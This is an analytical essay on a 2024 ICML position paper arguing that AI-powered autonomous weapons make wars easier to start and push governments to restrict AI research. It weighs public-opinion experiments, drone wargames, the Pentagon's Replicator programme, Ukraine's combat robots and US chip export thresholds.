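# "AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research" (ICML 2024): the argument, the evidence and the response

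## What does the paper claim, and about which weapons?

*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) is a position paper by Riley Simmons-Edler, Ryan Badman, Shayne Longpre and Kanaka Rajan about autonomous weapon systems (AWS), weapons that can select and attack targets, or carry out other combat tasks, with little or no human control. They argue that going to war will be less politically damaging for countries that can send machines to fight in place of soldiers, so those countries will do it more often. They also argue that governments will come to see AI research as a military asset and restrict it, because the newest of these weapons run on machine learning, the family of methods behind most civilian AI.

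Simmons-Edler, Badman, Longpre and Rajan wrote the paper. Longpre was at the MIT Media Lab, and the other three were at Harvard, in both the medical school's neurobiology department and the Kempner Institute. They presented it orally at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences, in Vienna in July 2024. In ICML's programme, the title begins with the word *Position*, which marks a paper that argues for a view instead of reporting an experiment or proving a theorem.

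In the introduction, the authors complain that much of the alarm about AI in 2023 concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI able to match or outdo people at most tasks. They cite the March 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a pause in giant AI experiments. Weapons that armies were already deploying got much less attention, they argue, although the danger from them "requires fewer assumptions about the course of technological development".

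### The weapons

Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues define autonomous weapons systems (AWS) in their talk slides as "weapons that can make decisions autonomously", in particular with machine learning. This definition covers a lot of hardware, and the paper discusses air, land and sea weapons in turn.

The most battle-tested of these weapons is the loitering munition, a single-use drone that circles an area, finds a target and crashes into it. For years the main example was the Israeli Harpy, which searches for radars whose exact positions nobody knew at launch and returns if it finds none. By 2023 the researchers Bode and Watts had counted at least 24 models in 16 countries, and the targets had expanded from radars to armoured vehicles and people. Ukraine's former commander-in-chief singled out Russia's Lancet, which uses a small Nvidia computer to track its target, as hard to stop.

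Other uncrewed aircraft are designed to return from their missions. The XQ-58A Valkyrie, made by the American firm Kratos, flies as a "loyal wingman" beside a crewed fighter, defending it and carrying out attacks that would put a pilot at risk. Kratos has offered it for $2 million to $5 million each, less than some missiles cost. On the ground, the paper's leading example is THeMIS, a tracked vehicle from Milrem Robotics that was already in Ukraine. The authors describe it as capable of autonomous targeting. At sea, the leading example is the Orca, an uncrewed US Navy submarine of more than 50 tons that lays mines. Remote control of a submarine is difficult or impossible because seawater blocks radio signals. The authors remark that torpedoes and naval mines are already very simple AWS.

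The paper's survey includes systems that are not fully autonomous or are not weapons themselves. MAARS, a robot with machine guns and grenade launchers, steers itself but does not fire without human input. The survey also includes command software such as Lavender, the Israeli system that classifies people in Gaza as militants or civilians for targeting. Lavender does not fire weapons or replace soldiers on the battlefield, so it fits the paper's concerns about oversight much better than its argument about the human toll of war.

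### What "human-in-the-loop" covers

Armies usually answer concerns about such weapons by promising to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an attack. Simmons-Edler and colleagues say this is becoming "a meaningless phrase". It can describe an operator who watches live video, steers the drone and decides when to shoot. It can also describe one who looks at a target that software has already found and presses a "go" button, with little insight into why the software chose it. Manufacturers and governments are often vague about which arrangement a given weapon uses, or whether anyone has removed the human altogether in combat.

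The main argument about war depends on weapons replacing soldiers, not on how autonomous those weapons are. The abstract warns of "full or near-full autonomy", but in a statement at the end of the paper the authors write that they expect the same effects from tightly controlled weapons, provided the weapons are critical to warfare and take the place of people on the battlefield. The closing statement fits the argument better, because an operator who flies a drone from another continent is as safe as a general whose drones fly themselves. AI matters because it makes it possible to replace soldiers on a large scale. A weapon that chooses its own targets keeps working when the enemy jams the radio link, and an army can field more of these weapons than it has operators.

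### The generous assumption

Much of the debate over AWS is about whether machines should be allowed to decide to kill people, and how often they would kill the wrong ones. Simmons-Edler and colleagues set both questions aside by assuming a middle ground in which no treaty bans the weapons, but the weapons comply with basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than conventional forces would. They call this assumption optimistic and predict that many AWS will fall short of it. They would have preferred that nobody develop such weapons, but think it is probably too late for a full ban.

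This concession isolates a harm that engineers can't fix. A more accurate classifier would help with mistaken identity, but this harm arises because AWS spare the attacker's soldiers. The authors conclude that the risk to stability therefore grows as the weapons become more capable, even while civilian deaths fall.

They also describe the assumption as "the most conservative starting point", which seems half right. It is conservative about total harm, since real weapons will probably behave worse than the assumed ones. But the claim that AWS make wars easier to start depends on what the public at home will tolerate, and people accept a robot war more readily when it doesn't fill the news with dead civilians. Weapons that behaved worse would kill more people, but they might also increase opposition to the war at home, so the assumption favours this claim.

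The authors don't always keep to the assumption. For instance, they warn that war crimes are easier to hide on a battlefield with few soldiers or journalists. That fear is reasonable, but it presupposes that someone is committing war crimes.

### The argument, step by step

Laid out in order, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Machine learning lets machines take over combat roles that soldiers now fill.
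2. A country that attacks with machines loses equipment and money but few of its own people. On the slides, starting a war costs the aggressor "treasure, not blood".
3. Dead soldiers are a large part of what makes an offensive war unpopular at home, so the political cost of such a war falls.
4. Against a much weaker opponent, an invasion therefore meets less domestic resistance. The weaker country can no longer deter the attacker by killing its troops, and may turn to terrorism, assassination or attacks on civilians.
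5. Two countries of roughly equal strength can shoot at each other's robots "casually". Clashes like that are easy to begin, and they can escalate, which means growing into a more intense or wider conflict.
6. Wars therefore become more frequent and the world less stable, even if the average war kills fewer people. This is the conclusion about war.
7. Meanwhile, once national defence relies on AWS, machine learning and robotics become critical defence technologies. Governments that are ahead try to stay there with export controls, visa bans and limits on publication, and armies draw universities and companies into weapons work.
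8. Civilian AI research becomes less open and less international, and the weapons spread anyway, because the software and the modest chips they need are already widely available. This is the conclusion about research.

The conclusion about research could hold even if AWS never caused any extra wars, since it requires only that armies value the weapons highly. The conclusion about war also requires that the prospect of losing their own soldiers deters voters and leaders from fighting, and that this deterrent weakens when machines take the soldiers' place.

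The paper offers no new data on that point and no formal model. It argues from a review of other people's work, and the support is thin in places. For example, it supports the claim that invading a weaker country is politically easier with an AWS-heavy force by citing a US Marine Corps University paper on non-lethal uses of ground robots and an American Enterprise Institute report on a Pentagon drone programme. Experiments on public support for war address the question far more directly.

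The paper also doesn't quantify the trade-off between fewer, deadlier wars and more frequent, less deadly ones. The authors say only that an increase in the number of conflicts can outweigh the lives saved in any one of them. If AWS halved the deaths in an average war, the number of wars would have to more than double before total deaths rose, and the paper doesn't indicate whether an increase that large is likely. The effect on stability is separate from the death toll, because twice as many small wars means twice as many chances for one of them to become a large one.

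### From 2024 to late 2026

The authors wrote in 2024 that few countries had deployed most types of AWS, that the numbers were limited, and that no nation's defence relied on them. They thought AWS might take a more central role "possibly within 5-10 years", or between 2029 and 2034. China and Russia had named 2028 to 2030 as when they would begin to automate their forces in earnest.

Their main American example was Replicator, which the Pentagon unveiled in August 2023 as an answer to China's advantage in ships, missiles and troops. The program was meant to field cheap autonomous systems that commanders could accept losing. Simmons-Edler and colleagues wrote of "thousands or tens of thousands" of machines within 18 to 24 months, and considered low-cost fighter and bomber drones the prime candidates. The official target was only thousands of systems by August 2025, according to the Congressional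 Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. The systems named in the briefing include the Switchblade 600 loitering munition, the Altius-600 and Ghost-X drones, and a small uncrewed submarine, but no fighters or bombers.

Replicator missed its target. A former defence official cited by the Congressional Research Service said it had fielded hundreds of systems by summer 2025, and several current and former officials told DefenseScoop (2025) much the same. The Pentagon dissolved the programme late that year and folded it into the new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), according to a commentary in Defense One (2026).

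Whether that counts as failure is disputed. Kathleen Hicks, who launched Replicator as deputy defence secretary, and Aaron Sherman, her speechwriter, wrote an insider history of it, *Move Fast and Scale*. They put the cost of the programme's first phase at about $1 billion over two years and maintain that its core survives under other names. They note that when someone asked the head of US Indo-Pacific Command about Replicator in December 2025, he answered "It's alive," a line from *Young Frankenstein*. Hicks and Sherman are defending their own record, but the budget supports their claim. DAWG received $225.9 million for fiscal 2026, and the Pentagon requested up to $54.6 billion for 2027, about 240 times as much (DefenseScoop, 2026). Most of the requested money depended on Congress passing a reconciliation bill, a special budget measure, and Breaking Defense (2026) called relying on it a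 bet.

The reorganisation has continued. In July 2026 the Pentagon put DAWG and every other uncrewed programme under one manager (statement reprinted in Seapower Magazine, 2026). In September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The command still needs legislation, and the target date for establishing it is 1 October 2027, according to Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. A separate scheme, the Drone Dominance Program, plans to buy about 60,000 small drones from the winners of its latest competition, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*. These drones aren't necessarily autonomous weapons.

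Ukraine has moved faster and had less choice. Livingstone (2026) reported in *‘We don’t have infantry’* that by February 2026 machines were holding a growing share of its front line against a larger Russian army. *The Next Big Thing in the Ukraine War* (Jacoby, 2026) describes how Ukraine expanded its use of ground robots over the summer for supply runs, evacuations and assaults. In *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*, the state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media put the August total above 25,000. That figure includes supply runs and evacuations of the wounded as well as combat, so it is stronger evidence of robots sparing soldiers from danger than of robots attacking.

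Two operations in the autumn were clearly attacks. In the first, Ukraine's Third Army Corps said that bomber drones had carried explosive ground robots more than 10 kilometres into Russian-held territory in the Donetsk region, and called it the first operation of its kind, according to The Moscow Times' *Украина впервые применила боевых роботов против российской армии в Донбассе* (2026). The Cipher Brief's *How Ukraine's Ground Robots Are Changing the Battlefield* (2026) describes the robots' role in the operation, named Vivaldi, as breaking through enemy lines and clearing the way for infantry. In the later attack, 28 armed ground robots advanced without troops and were stopped by Russian drones, Axe (2026) reports in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*. Axe doubts that the defeat will matter much, because Ukraine is building tens of thousands of such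 robots.

That assault comes very close to what Simmons-Edler and colleagues call human-independent use, in which autonomous weapons fight with no meaningful human presence on the battlefield. It came a little over two years after their paper, well inside their 5-to-10-year window. For their argument that wars are politically easier to start when fewer soldiers die, it doesn't matter whether operators or software steered the robots, because no Ukrainian soldier was in the assault to be killed. But Ukraine is the defender, and it sends robots because it is short of infantry. Its experience is good evidence that machines can take over soldiers' jobs, and almost no evidence about whether a country with soldiers to spare would start a war because it had robots.

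The United States better fits the paper's picture of a strong military on the aggressor's side. The Pentagon says it has delivered thousands of robotic systems to the Middle East for Operation Epic Fury, its 2026 campaign against Iran, according to *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech* (2026), a news item based on the department's own release. The number delivered can't show whether having those systems made it easier to decide to fight.

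## Do weapons that spare soldiers make war more likely?

Nobody can test whether the decision to attack Iran would have been different without robots, so the best evidence on whether such weapons make war more likely comes from experiments. Simmons-Edler and colleagues ran none, but they predict that voters will more readily accept wars against weak countries and that strong countries will clash with each other more often. Other researchers had already begun to test these predictions, mostly using drones that a person flies remotely.

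### How sparing soldiers could lead to war

The paper argues that an invader that sends machines faces less opposition at home, and that a weak country that can't kill the invader's soldiers may turn to terrorism instead. Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside had already made the argument about domestic opposition in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023).

Between countries of similar strength, the worry is that autonomous weapons may make both sides careless. Shooting down a crewed jet can kill someone, and both governments know that the pilot's country may want revenge. Destroying a robot seems more like property damage, so both may send machines further into disputed areas and shoot at each other's machines more freely.

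A standard model supports the idea that countries are more likely to go to war when they expect smaller losses, and Walsh and Schulzke (2018) apply it to drones in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*. In the model, war brings losses to both sides, so there is usually a range of settlements that both prefer to fighting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two countries dispute territory worth 100. The attacker has a 60% chance of taking it, and war would inflict losses worth 20 on each side. The attacker expects to gain 40 by fighting (60 minus 20), so it will accept any settlement worth more than that. The defender expects to be left with 20 (40 minus 20), so it will give up anything short of 80. Both therefore prefer any settlement that gives the attacker between 40 and 80 to war.

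If machines cut the attacker's losses from fighting to 5, the range of deals both sides would accept shrinks to between 55 and 80. Countries that misjudge each other's strength are more likely to miss a narrow range than a wide one, so war becomes more likely. But a deal is still possible, on better terms for the attacker. These weapons might win more territory through threats than through invasions, and a count of wars would miss that harm.

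### When more wars outweigh milder ones

If AWS made wars less deadly but more frequent, total deaths could fall or rise. Suppose ten wars kill an average of 10,000 people each, or 100,000 in all. If AWS cut the average to 4,000, it would take 25 wars, 2.5 times as many, to kill 100,000 people. In general, if average deaths per war fall by a fraction *r*, total deaths return to their original level when wars become 1/(1 − *r*) times as frequent.

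A 60% drop in deaths per war is a high estimate for the lopsided wars in this argument. AWS spare the attacker's soldiers, but when a strong country invades a weak one, most of the dead are likely to be from the weak one. If only 1,000 of the 10,000 dead would have been the attacker's soldiers, saving all of them cuts deaths by 10%, and an 11% rise in the number of wars cancels the benefit. That holds even if the weapons kill no more civilians than soldiers would, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues assume.

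The risk of escalation also depends on how many clashes there are and how likely each one is to become a war. Suppose two rivals have ten clashes a year between crewed forces, and each clash independently has a 2% chance of becoming a war. The chance of at least one war in a year is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If robots raise the number of clashes to 40 a year and the chance per clash halves to 1%, the yearly risk rises to 33%. If the chance per clash falls to 0.25% instead, the yearly risk drops to just under 10%. Judging whether robots make war more likely therefore requires evidence about how people respond to clashes as well as how many clashes occur.

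### Do voters care who does the fighting?

Walsh and Schulzke tested the domestic argument on Americans. In one experiment, the polling firm YouGov recruited a representative sample of 1,000 adults, who imagined being secretary of defense and made five choices, each between two planned attacks. The plans varied at random in six respects, including the weapon, the goal, the chance of success and the likely harm to civilians. Respondents were 7.3 percentage points less likely to choose an attack by ground troops than a drone strike. The gap between drones and crewed aircraft was 1.4 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

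Other features of the plan mattered more. A high likelihood of civilian casualties lowered support for a plan by 15.9 points compared with a low one, and a high chance of success raised it by 18.3. A weapon that spared soldiers but was much more dangerous to civilians could easily lose support overall.

The goal also mattered. Respondents were 10.9 points less likely to choose an attack that protected oil shipments than one that denied al-Qaeda a safe haven. This suggests that a weak country trying to deter a US invasion through terrorism might instead give the American public a reason for war that it finds more convincing than the original one.

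For another experiment, Walsh and Schulzke wrote a mock news story about al-Qaeda bases in Yemen. Each reader saw a version in which the United States planned to attack with drones, crewed aircraft or paratroopers. All three plans were popular. In the representative sample, the odds of stronger support were 28% lower for paratroopers than for drones, after adjusting for characteristics such as party and age. Readers expected more American casualties from a ground attack, but they didn't expect it to be less successful or worse for civilians. This suggests that casualties explain the difference in support, although the drone version had stated that no American personnel would be at risk.

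If drones make war seem to require no sacrifice, people should also stop caring whether it is necessary. Walsh and Schulzke tested this with a story about insurgents threatening a bridge in Iraq. Half the readers learned that alternatives, such as airlifting in more Iraqi troops to defend the bridge, would probably work. This reduced support for the attack by roughly 10 to 20%, whether it used drones or ground troops.

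Walsh and Schulzke conclude that drones raise support modestly and would tip the balance only when opinion is closely divided. The gap between drones and crewed aircraft is small because Americans have grown used to air campaigns in which few pilots die. But occupying a country is hard to do with air power alone, and it still exposes soldiers to attack. Robots that could replace infantry would therefore raise public support much more than a bomber without a crew does, and none of these experiments tested support for an occupation by machines.

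#### When the weather picks the weapon

Comparing drones and troops in this way is a problem because people can infer something about a conflict from a government's choice of weapons. In 2014 polls that Walsh and Schulzke reproduce, 71% of Americans favoured air strikes on Islamic State in Iraq and 39% favoured sending ground troops. Some of that gap surely reflects the belief that ground troops mean a longer and larger war.

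McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, tried to remove such clues. They were particularly concerned that leaders may pick drones for conflicts that would be unusually dangerous for ground troops. In three new experiments based on the earlier design, they led people to believe that the weather had determined whether drones or ground troops were used. Support for the attack no longer differed between drones and ground troops.

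This seriously weakens the simplest version of the domestic argument, that the public backs an attack more strongly just because no soldier is at risk. It also means part or all of the modest effect in the 2018 experiments may have come from what people inferred about the mission.

Casualties may still matter politically. The original experiments described limited attacks, in which participants could expect few American deaths even if troops went in, whereas an invasion might kill thousands of soldiers over several years. The political scientist John Mueller, whose work Walsh and Schulzke discuss, found that support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell as casualties mounted, steeply at first and then more slowly. Later researchers dispute how much of such declines casualties explain. Still, if AWS prevent them, their main political effect would be to keep wars going, which a question about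 whether to launch one attack can't measure.

Leaders may also act on a mistaken belief about the public. Walsh and Schulzke cite several researchers who think American officials overestimate how much voters mind casualties. A president who wrongly expects a backlash over dead soldiers will still be more willing to send robots, so experiments on voters can weaken the domestic argument but can't refute it.

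### What happens after someone shoots down a drone?

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet. Russia responded with air strikes on Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, opens with this pair of incidents and then recreates the comparison in a controlled wargame. He recruited 28 people with military experience and split them into seven teams, each acting as a US military planning cell. In the scenario, a fictional country called Katunia had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of a US ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, while the other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board were dead. The scenario was otherwise the same, and each team had 30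 minutes to agree on a response.

All three teams that lost a crew proposed a military strike in retaliation, while none of the four that lost a drone did. People in the drone games joked, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." In the crewed games, an Army colonel announced that the gloves were off, and two teams wanted to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies.

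Seven games is a small sample, but the split is hard to attribute to luck. If three of the teams would have proposed strikes whichever kind of aircraft they lost, chance would have put exactly those three in the crewed games one time in 35. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US military officers, who chose a response on a five-step scale from no action to a limited air strike. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued or captured. Officers seem to treat losing a crewed aircraft as more serious even if nobody dies.

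These results give less reason to fear that a fight between robots will easily become a fight between armies. Some reason remains, because the drone teams still worried that doing nothing would invite more attacks. One team planned to send fighter jets to escort the next drones and threatened to use force if Katunia fired again. The escorts would put pilots in danger again, so a second shootdown could start the crisis that using a drone had avoided. Lin-Greenberg warns that repeated attacks on drones could provoke stronger responses, especially from a country with few drones.

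He also agrees with half of the peer argument. Leaders who expect no retaliation for shooting down a drone may do it more often, and he reports finding this in another wargame. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had asked about both halves in 2016. For its *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*, Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Ben FitzGerald described a territorial dispute to 259 Americans recruited online. Of those who read about an enemy drone in the disputed area, 72% approved of shooting it down, compared with 45% of those who read about a crewed aircraft. But when the enemy had shot down one of their own country's aircraft, 23% wanted to shoot down the next enemy plane if the lost aircraft was a drone, compared with 64% if it was crewed.

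Those answers allow a very rough comparison of the overall risk. If we treat the approval rates as probabilities, which they aren't, sending a drone into the disputed area leads to a shootdown and then a reprisal 17% of the time (0.72 × 0.23), compared with 29% for a crewed aircraft (0.45 × 0.64). Drones would then be as dangerous overall if countries sent them in about 1.7 times as often as crewed aircraft. That ratio doesn't seem hard to reach. Lin-Greenberg puts the price of a Predator at just over $4 million, against $17 million for an MC-12, and respondents in the CNAS survey were more willing to send drones into the disputed area.

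The restraint may also be weaker where it matters most. CNAS put the same questions to 263 people in India, which has a long-running territorial dispute with Pakistan. They were much more willing than the Americans to escalate after losing a drone, and there was no statistically significant difference between their responses to losing a drone and a crewed aircraft. The researchers suggest this is because Indians are more used to cross-border clashes. If so, frequent clashes might erode the restraint that makes drone losses seem harmless.

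Lin-Greenberg has since developed his argument in *The Remote Revolution*, a book about drones and statecraft. At a Boston University talk in February 2026, described by Vercesi (2026), he said that drones lower the threshold for starting confrontations but make each one less likely to escalate. He expects more frequent conflicts of generally lower intensity. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also expect more low-intensity conflicts, but they disagree with him about how often these will escalate. The wargames and surveys cannot measure that, because they cover only one or two incidents and the concern is about a long series of them.

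The experiments also treat the machine as the target of an attack. A Predator on a spying mission hurts nobody when it crashes, but an armed robot may kill the other side's soldiers before anyone destroys it. The country that lost those soldiers would be in the position of Lin-Greenberg's crewed teams. The peer argument works best when both rivals have moved most of their people out of range, and much less well when a robot army faces a human one.

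### What autonomy changes

All of this evidence on shootdowns concerns aircraft flown by pilots on the ground. Autonomous machines don't need a pilot each or a working radio link, so the number of operators no longer limits the number of possible clashes. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, list speed, cost and resistance to jamming as the main reasons armies want more autonomy.

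Autonomy might also make each clash more dangerous. Lin-Greenberg's teams held back after half an hour of discussion, in which people who wanted to retaliate had to persuade colleagues who didn't. Two autonomous systems could exchange fire many times before anyone held such a discussion. Grey and Segerie compare this to the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading helped send some share prices down to a cent within minutes. The danger is plausible, but the analogy can't show how likely it is.

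Voters may be less comfortable with autonomous weapons than with remotely controlled ones, which would cancel some of the political benefit of sparing soldiers. Walsh and Schulzke predicted this for drones in 2018, and a more recent survey partly supports their prediction. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, about six military uses of AI. In every country, people were least willing to accept a system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. They were more willing to accept AI that picks out targets or suggests attacks. A government could therefore avoid much of the discomfort by keeping a person in the loop, even if that person did little more than press a button.

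Ondřej Rosendorf and three colleagues ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, which Peace Research Center Prague summarises in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* They varied what people read about the risk of hitting the wrong target, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. The information about risk affected opinion in similar ways in all four countries. The type of enemy made no significant difference, which suggests that the results of earlier American experiments weren't due only to the use of terrorists as targets. Chinese respondents were the most supportive overall.

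Jungherr's and Rosendorf's teams both measured whether people approve of using autonomous weapons. Neither tested whether having the weapons makes people or governments more willing to start a war.

Grey and Segerie nevertheless write that "studies suggest" countries are "more willing to initiate conflicts" when they can use autonomous systems in place of troops. They give no source for that sentence. The paragraph's only citation, at the end of the next sentence, is to Simmons-Edler and colleagues, whose position paper predicts this effect but contains no study of it. The most closely related experiments asked individuals about remotely piloted drones, and the one in which the weather determined the choice of weapon found no difference in support.

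## Will military demand for AI lead to restrictions on research?

Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect that once armies rely on autonomous weapons, governments will restrict AI research and draw more researchers into building the weapons.

### From weapons to restrictions

If a country's defence rests on machine learning, better models strengthen its army, and discoveries published in open journals help its rivals as much as its friends. The resources that matter are skilled people, large datasets and chips, and a handful of countries have long dominated all three. "AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research" draws on the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider's argument that military dominance can be less stable than it looks when it rests on a scarce resource. A country in the lead has a reason to stop that resource from spreading. The paper suggests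 that, in the long run, countries might fight over AI resources as they have fought over oil.

In their conference talk, Simmons-Edler and colleagues predicted that visa restrictions on researchers will get worse, controls on chip exports will tighten, "military-civil fusion" will spread, and armies will fund more dual-use research, meaning work with both civilian and military applications. Military-civil fusion is China's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military institutions. By 2021, 48 Chinese universities and 45 companies were working on uncrewed undersea vehicles. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect developing countries to copy the policy, because few can afford separate, well-funded civilian and military research.

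All four trends had begun before the talk, so the forecasts concern which way they will move. The forecasts could come true even if the full argument is wrong, since visas and chip controls could tighten for reasons unrelated to autonomous weapons.

"AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research" cites the Cold War as a precedent, when the US government restricted nuclear scientists' travel and blocked publication of some of their research. The paper's main example of such a policy backfiring is Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 US officials accused him of communist ties and revoked his security clearance. They kept him in the country for five years, then deported him to China, where he became the father of its rocket programme.

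Qian's case is a poor analogy for most visa bans because he already had the knowledge that the United States wanted to protect, and deporting him sent it to China. Banning a student who has not yet arrived at least withholds the training. The stronger objection to such a ban is that people can now learn machine learning almost anywhere.

### Why the authors think restrictions would fail

A tracked robot that can drive itself, spot soldiers and shoot at them needs methods that engineers have already developed for self-driving cars and computer vision. Combining them in a weapon takes work, but engineers who can do it aren't scarce. Much of the software is free to download, and the paper argues that the chance to restrict the field has largely passed.

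The paper also argues that chip controls miss the chips that autonomous weapons use. A drone has little room, power or time for computing, so it runs much smaller models than a chatbot does. Despite heavy sanctions, Russia has fielded many autonomous weapons in Ukraine, including the Lancet, which carries an Nvidia computer.

The paper favors protecting military datasets and trained weapon models instead. It predicts that the quality of military data will be the main limit on how well these weapons work, and civilian data, collected for other purposes, is a weak substitute. Protecting a dataset on a secure server seems feasible, but a trained model is harder to protect once thousands of drones carry copies into enemy territory, where some will land without exploding. A country at war can also gather its own data.

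The argument from small models may not hold for long either. Elsewhere, the paper urges researchers to resist the use of large pretrained models in weapons, because they would be more useful for building general-purpose machines that can fight without people nearby. If that is right, access to large-scale computing will matter more as the weapons improve, and controls on powerful chips will be less futile than the paper claims.

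### How far is a drone's chip below the export limit?

The paper supports its point about chips with one example. The American company Shield AI lists the computer that its V-Bat drone needs to fly autonomously, and the specifications match Nvidia's Jetson Orin NX, which Nvidia rates at 100 TOPS (trillion operations per second). The paper gives the US export threshold as 4800 TOPS and concludes that this is "over 48 times more powerful" than the drone's computer.

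The threshold isn't in TOPS. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the rule that the paper cites, 4800 is a chip's "total processing performance" (TPP):

TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of each operation

Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip multiplies. The bureau, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, gives the example of a chip that reaches 4800 with 600 TOPS at 8 bits or 300 TOPS at 16 bits. If the Jetson's 100 TOPS are 8-bit operations, its score is 800, one sixth of the 4800 threshold.

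The gap may be 12-fold, because some chipmakers advertise "sparse" TOPS, which apply only when the chip can skip part of the arithmetic (Qualcomm, *Dense TOPS vs. sparse TOPS*, 2025). The bureau counts only "dense" operations, with nothing skipped. If the Jetson's 100 TOPS is a sparse figure and skipping doubles the speed, its dense figure is 50 TOPS and its score falls to 400.

The paper's conclusion still holds after the correction. The 2023 rule exempts any chip that scores below 4800 and isn't designed or marketed for data centres. The Jetson does fall under a separate entry, which covers chips of 8 TOPS or more without multiplying by bit length, but that entry's controls are much lighter and affect only a few countries. China may not need to import the chip anyway. Samsung makes the Jetson with a process from 2018, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC already advertises a more advanced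 one.

The smaller gap does make the conclusion less durable. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a computer for robots that went on sale in August 2025, has an advertised peak of 2,070 trillion 4-bit operations per second, assuming sparsity. Halving that to remove the effect of sparsity and multiplying by 4 bits gives a score of 4,140, only 14% below the threshold of 4,800. Thor can draw 130 watts, so it suits a ground vehicle better than a small drone. Even for chips above the threshold, the 2023 rule has an exception if they are not meant for data centres, though exporters must notify the government first.

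### What governments have done since

US chip policy has both tightened and loosened. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) revised the chip controls and added a control on the weights of some advanced AI models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The control applied only to models whose developers keep the weights private. It came close to the restrictions on software that the authors feared. In May the Commerce Department, under a new president, said it would rescind the framework.

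Nvidia's sales to China followed a similar pattern. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. The government reversed course in July, and in December President Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 in return for a 25% cut. The July and December decisions went against the forecast that chip controls would keep tightening.

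Visa policy also wavered. Since 2020 the United States has barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support military-civil fusion. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would revoke the visas of some Chinese students, including those in "critical fields". By August, Trump was saying that the country would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States.

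Scientific bodies can also end up enforcing government restrictions. In 2019 the IEEE, which publishes engineering journals and runs conferences, stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers after the US government put the company on a trade blacklist. It dropped the rule within days. The dispute was more about telecoms than weapons.

Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) forecast in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that limits on software and algorithms are likely to follow those on hardware. They add that uncertainty makes the problem worse, because officials who can't tell how much AI matters to national security may restrict too much as a precaution. The withdrawn control on model weights shows that governments are willing to try such limits and can drop them quickly.

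### What the Pentagon asks universities for

Funding can redirect research without a ban. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) studied the calls for proposals through which the Pentagon offers grants. Of 9,292 Pentagon documents from a US government database, they kept the 7,187 that were PDFs, which date from 2007 to 2023. They made this collection searchable, grouped calls with nearly identical titles to find recurring programmes, and used a statistical method to sort passages by topic. They then chose documents to read closely, so their findings are interpretations of selected calls, not counts.

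They found military aims even in calls for "basic research", which the Pentagon defines as work with no specific application in mind. One fellowship's 2024 call invited "blue sky" ideas but required them to be relevant to long-term national security needs. The fellowship also aimed to train students for the defence workforce. An Army programme for historically Black colleges suggested that research on laser sensing could help direct artillery fire.

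The calls also changed over time. In 2017 and 2018, some officials dismissed deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, for its "crippling fragility", and several calls prohibited it. By 2024 the fellowship was promoting AI in mathematics, neuroscience and materials science. In 2016 its neuroscience section included brain-machine interfaces to help people recover from brain injuries, but in later versions the interfaces were meant to connect soldiers with AI systems.

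This gives qualified support to the prediction that military money will pull civilian research towards dual-use topics. The calls show what officials hoped to fund, but not which projects won grants or what the researchers then did. Academic research also influences the calls, since new techniques tended to appear in them soon after becoming popular among academics. Widder and colleagues call this two-way influence "mutual enlistment".

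A university can accept much more military funding without much censorship, though Simmons-Edler and colleagues treat the two as parts of one trend. Carnegie Mellon University, where Gururaja works, gets 42% of its research funding from the Pentagon. By default, its researchers must be free to publish their results, but the university allows exceptions and runs separate units for restricted work.

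### Anthropic and the Pentagon

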